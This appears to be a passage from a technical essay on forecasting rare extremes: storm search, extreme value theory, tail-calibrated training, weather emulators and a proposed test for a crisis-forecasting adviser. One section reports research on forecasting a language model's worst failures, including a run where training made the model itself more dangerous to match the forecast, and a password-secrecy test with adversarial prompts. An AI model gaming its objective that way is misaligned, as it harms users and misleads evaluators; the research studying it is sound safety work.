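Optimisation can find extreme events even faster, but it does not give them probability weights. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the weather of September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which went north to Canada, into a storm like Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They found one with a lower central pressure than Sandy's. None of 1,000 randomly perturbed forecasts came close to it. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms for emergency planning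 and as synthetic training data, but they note that the method does not estimate how probable the storms are. A model trained on them could learn what such storms look like but not how often they occur.

### Extrapolating beyond the record

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events larger than any on record from the pattern of the largest ones. Because it can use real records, it can in principle be calibrated to the world. For many kinds of data, the amount *y* by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

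P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a negative ξ means outcomes have an upper limit, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ).

Suppose 1% of crises pass a certain level of damage, and the government wants to know how often damage exceeds that level by at least 5σ. This happens in about 1 crisis in 100,000 if ξ is −0.1, 1 in 15,000 if it is 0, and 1 in 2,100 if it is 0.3. An archive with only two catastrophes has too little data to show which value is right. The method also assumes that the pattern just above the threshold continues further out, and that the record includes the kinds of event that cause the worst outcomes. The second assumption fails if, for example, the record covers a century of border skirmishes but none that turned nuclear.

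Lancelin and colleagues tried this method on sets of 400 simulated summers. The range of estimates included the right answer even for the rarest heatwaves, but for those that occur about once in 10,000 years, it was up to four times as wide as the range from their own method.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, change the model itself so that its worst failures can be extrapolated more accurately from test results. They start from an existing method for forecasting these failures before release. Evaluators give each test prompt a risk score, based for example on the probability of a forbidden answer. They then fit a straight line to the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use. The forecast fails if rarer scores depart from this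 line, or if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method understated the highest risk for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

In their training method, each step splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. The loss is the squared error of the line's forecasts for the highest scores in the large set:

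loss = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*Q̂*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)²,

where *Y*ⱼ is the *j*-th highest score, *Q̂*ⱼ is the forecast for it and *w*ⱼ is a weight. A model could reduce this loss by becoming as dangerous as the forecast. In one run without safeguards, the error on new tasks fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a risk score.

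In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Evaluators used 44 prompts to forecast the worst result among 891, about three of which were adversarial. For new passwords, the method reduced the forecast's squared error in log-probability by a factor of about 60, from roughly 3.1 to 0.05. Direct safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a navigation game with rare traps, the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than the 15 from ordinary training for reward. Correcting the forecast afterwards raised these factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

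The new training changed the password model's answers to ordinary prompts less than direct safety training did, by a factor of over a hundred on one measure but only about two on another. The first attempts to apply it to toxic prompts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, with better forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The training needs risk scores for as many prompts as the model would receive in the deployment being simulated, which would be expensive for a model with billions of users.

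These forecasts are about the model's own behaviour, which training can change. If developers applied the same loss to a simulator's rollouts, they would straighten the tail of the simulated outcomes without changing how often real border crises end in catastrophe.

### Giving the tail more weight

Developers can also put more emphasis on extremes when training a forecasting model. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this on wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. One adds a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to the ordinary CRPS during training. The other adds a penalty for tail miscalibration at wind speeds above 12.5 m/s. The table shows how each addition changed miscalibration on later data, so negative numbers are improvements.

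| Forecaster | Addition to the loss | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Weighted score | −45% | +14% |
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% |
| Neural network, fixed type of curve | Weighted score | −49% | −10% |
| Neural network, fixed type of curve | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted score | −49% | −1% |
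| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% |

The 187% figure looks worse than it is because the simple model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail improved more than the rest deteriorated. The weighted score seems the better choice here, since it improved the tail by almost half in every model with little deterioration elsewhere. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) examines whether tuning the weights can ease this "body-tail trade-off".

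Wessel and colleagues also trained each kind of network 100 times with different random starting values. With the ordinary CRPS alone, the 100 versions had nearly equal scores, but their tail calibration varied widely. Some of the fixed-curve networks were reasonably calibrated for strong winds, while others were badly miscalibrated. In the border loop, one training run with poor tail calibration could therefore distort the next generation's data without noticeably changing the average score.

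These forecasts are calibrated to real winds because the researchers trained and tested them on observations. However, winds exceeded the threshold about 2.5% of the time, and there was too little data to test the forecasts on much rarer events.

Developers who can't retrain a model can correct its forecasts instead. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) presents a method that does this using outcomes held out from training. The method adjusts the probability of passing a threshold separately from the distribution above it, and leaves the relative probabilities below the threshold unchanged. On eight standard datasets, with the threshold near the top 10% of outcomes, it reduced the average tail calibration error from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. When it was combined with tail-weighted training, the error fell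 to 12.9 points.

When very few outcomes passed the threshold, the correction could make calibration worse unless the researchers shrank it towards no change. The border analysts have only two catastrophes, so they would face this risk. They could generate thousands more from rollouts, but the correction would then pull the adviser's forecasts towards the simulator's catastrophe rate.

### An emulator with realistic extremes

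In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) show how well a learned simulator can reproduce another simulator's rare extremes. Their emulator, HiRO-ACEv2, imitates X-SHiELD, a physics-based model that simulates global weather on a grid of about 3 km. One network generates coarse weather in six-hour steps, and another adds the fine detail. They trained both networks on nine years of X-SHiELD output and held out a tenth year for testing. For that year, the emulator's distributions of rain, wind and air pressure closely matched X-SHiELD's up to about the 99.9999th percentile. The emulator used roughly 0.3% of the energy X-SHiELD needs.

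The researchers improved results for extremes partly by training the detail network on tropical regions eight times as often as on others. They used no weights to correct for this oversampling. The omission probably did little harm, because they selected samples by location and not by how violent each storm turned out to be. They saw no significant loss of accuracy elsewhere.

The 99.9999th percentile refers to values in single grid cells at single moments. The test year has about 70 billion of these values, so around 70,000 lie beyond that percentile, many in the same storms. Matching them is impressive, but it isn't evidence about storms that occur once in a million years.

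Peak winds in the strongest cyclones were also too low, and a well-known coastal wind in Croatia was about 15% too weak. Over ten years, the coarse network produced fewer cyclones than X-SHiELD, 69 a year compared with 75, but slightly more strong ones. Kwa and colleagues say that the current version can't generate weather consistent with ERA5, the reconstruction of real weather, or with a warmer climate. The emulator is therefore calibrated to X-SHiELD. The researchers did not train a second emulator on its output.

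### A test that separates the simulator from the world

Researchers could test which of the two a border adviser is calibrated to. Before any training, they would set aside the most recent real crises and make sure that no model involved had been exposed to their outcomes. They would keep a frozen copy of the first-generation model. They would also build a simulator with hand-written rules or human players, without using anything from the archive.

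After each generation, the latest and frozen models would forecast the same held-out crises and positions in the independent simulator, where replaying a position gives the true probabilities. The latest model would also forecast its own rollouts. Different patterns in the results could indicate different faults.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The latest model is right about its own rollouts and wrong elsewhere | It is calibrated only to its own simulations |
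| Both models are equally wrong about real crises | The error was there before the loop began |
| The latest model is worse than the frozen one on real crises and in the independent simulator | Retraining caused the damage |
| The latest model is better in the independent simulator and worse on real crises | The independent simulator shares some of the loop's mistakes |

Comparing 10,000 rollouts from the frozen model with 10,000 from the latest would take little compute and give early warning of a change in how often the models simulate catastrophes. A drop from 1% in the frozen model to 0.3% in the latest would reveal such a change, but not which rate was right.

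Real catastrophes alone would provide little evidence about which model is more accurate. If the frozen model correctly estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe per crisis and the latest model estimates 0.1%, each crisis provides on average only 0.02 bits of evidence for the frozen model. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 210 crises, more than the archive contains.

The stages used in splitting partly solve this problem, because the early ones are common enough to check against history. Suppose that 60 of the 200 real crises led to mobilisation, 12 of those to shooting, and 2 of those to catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of shooting after mobilisation is then about 11% to 32%, so a simulator that puts it at 2% would fail the check. For the last step, from shooting to catastrophe, the interval is 2% to 48%. Most simulators would pass that check, so this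 step would have to be tested mainly against the independent simulator.

Researchers could use each new crisis for both testing and training. Both models would forecast the crisis while its outcome was still unknown, and the researchers would add its record to the training set as real data only after scoring the forecasts.
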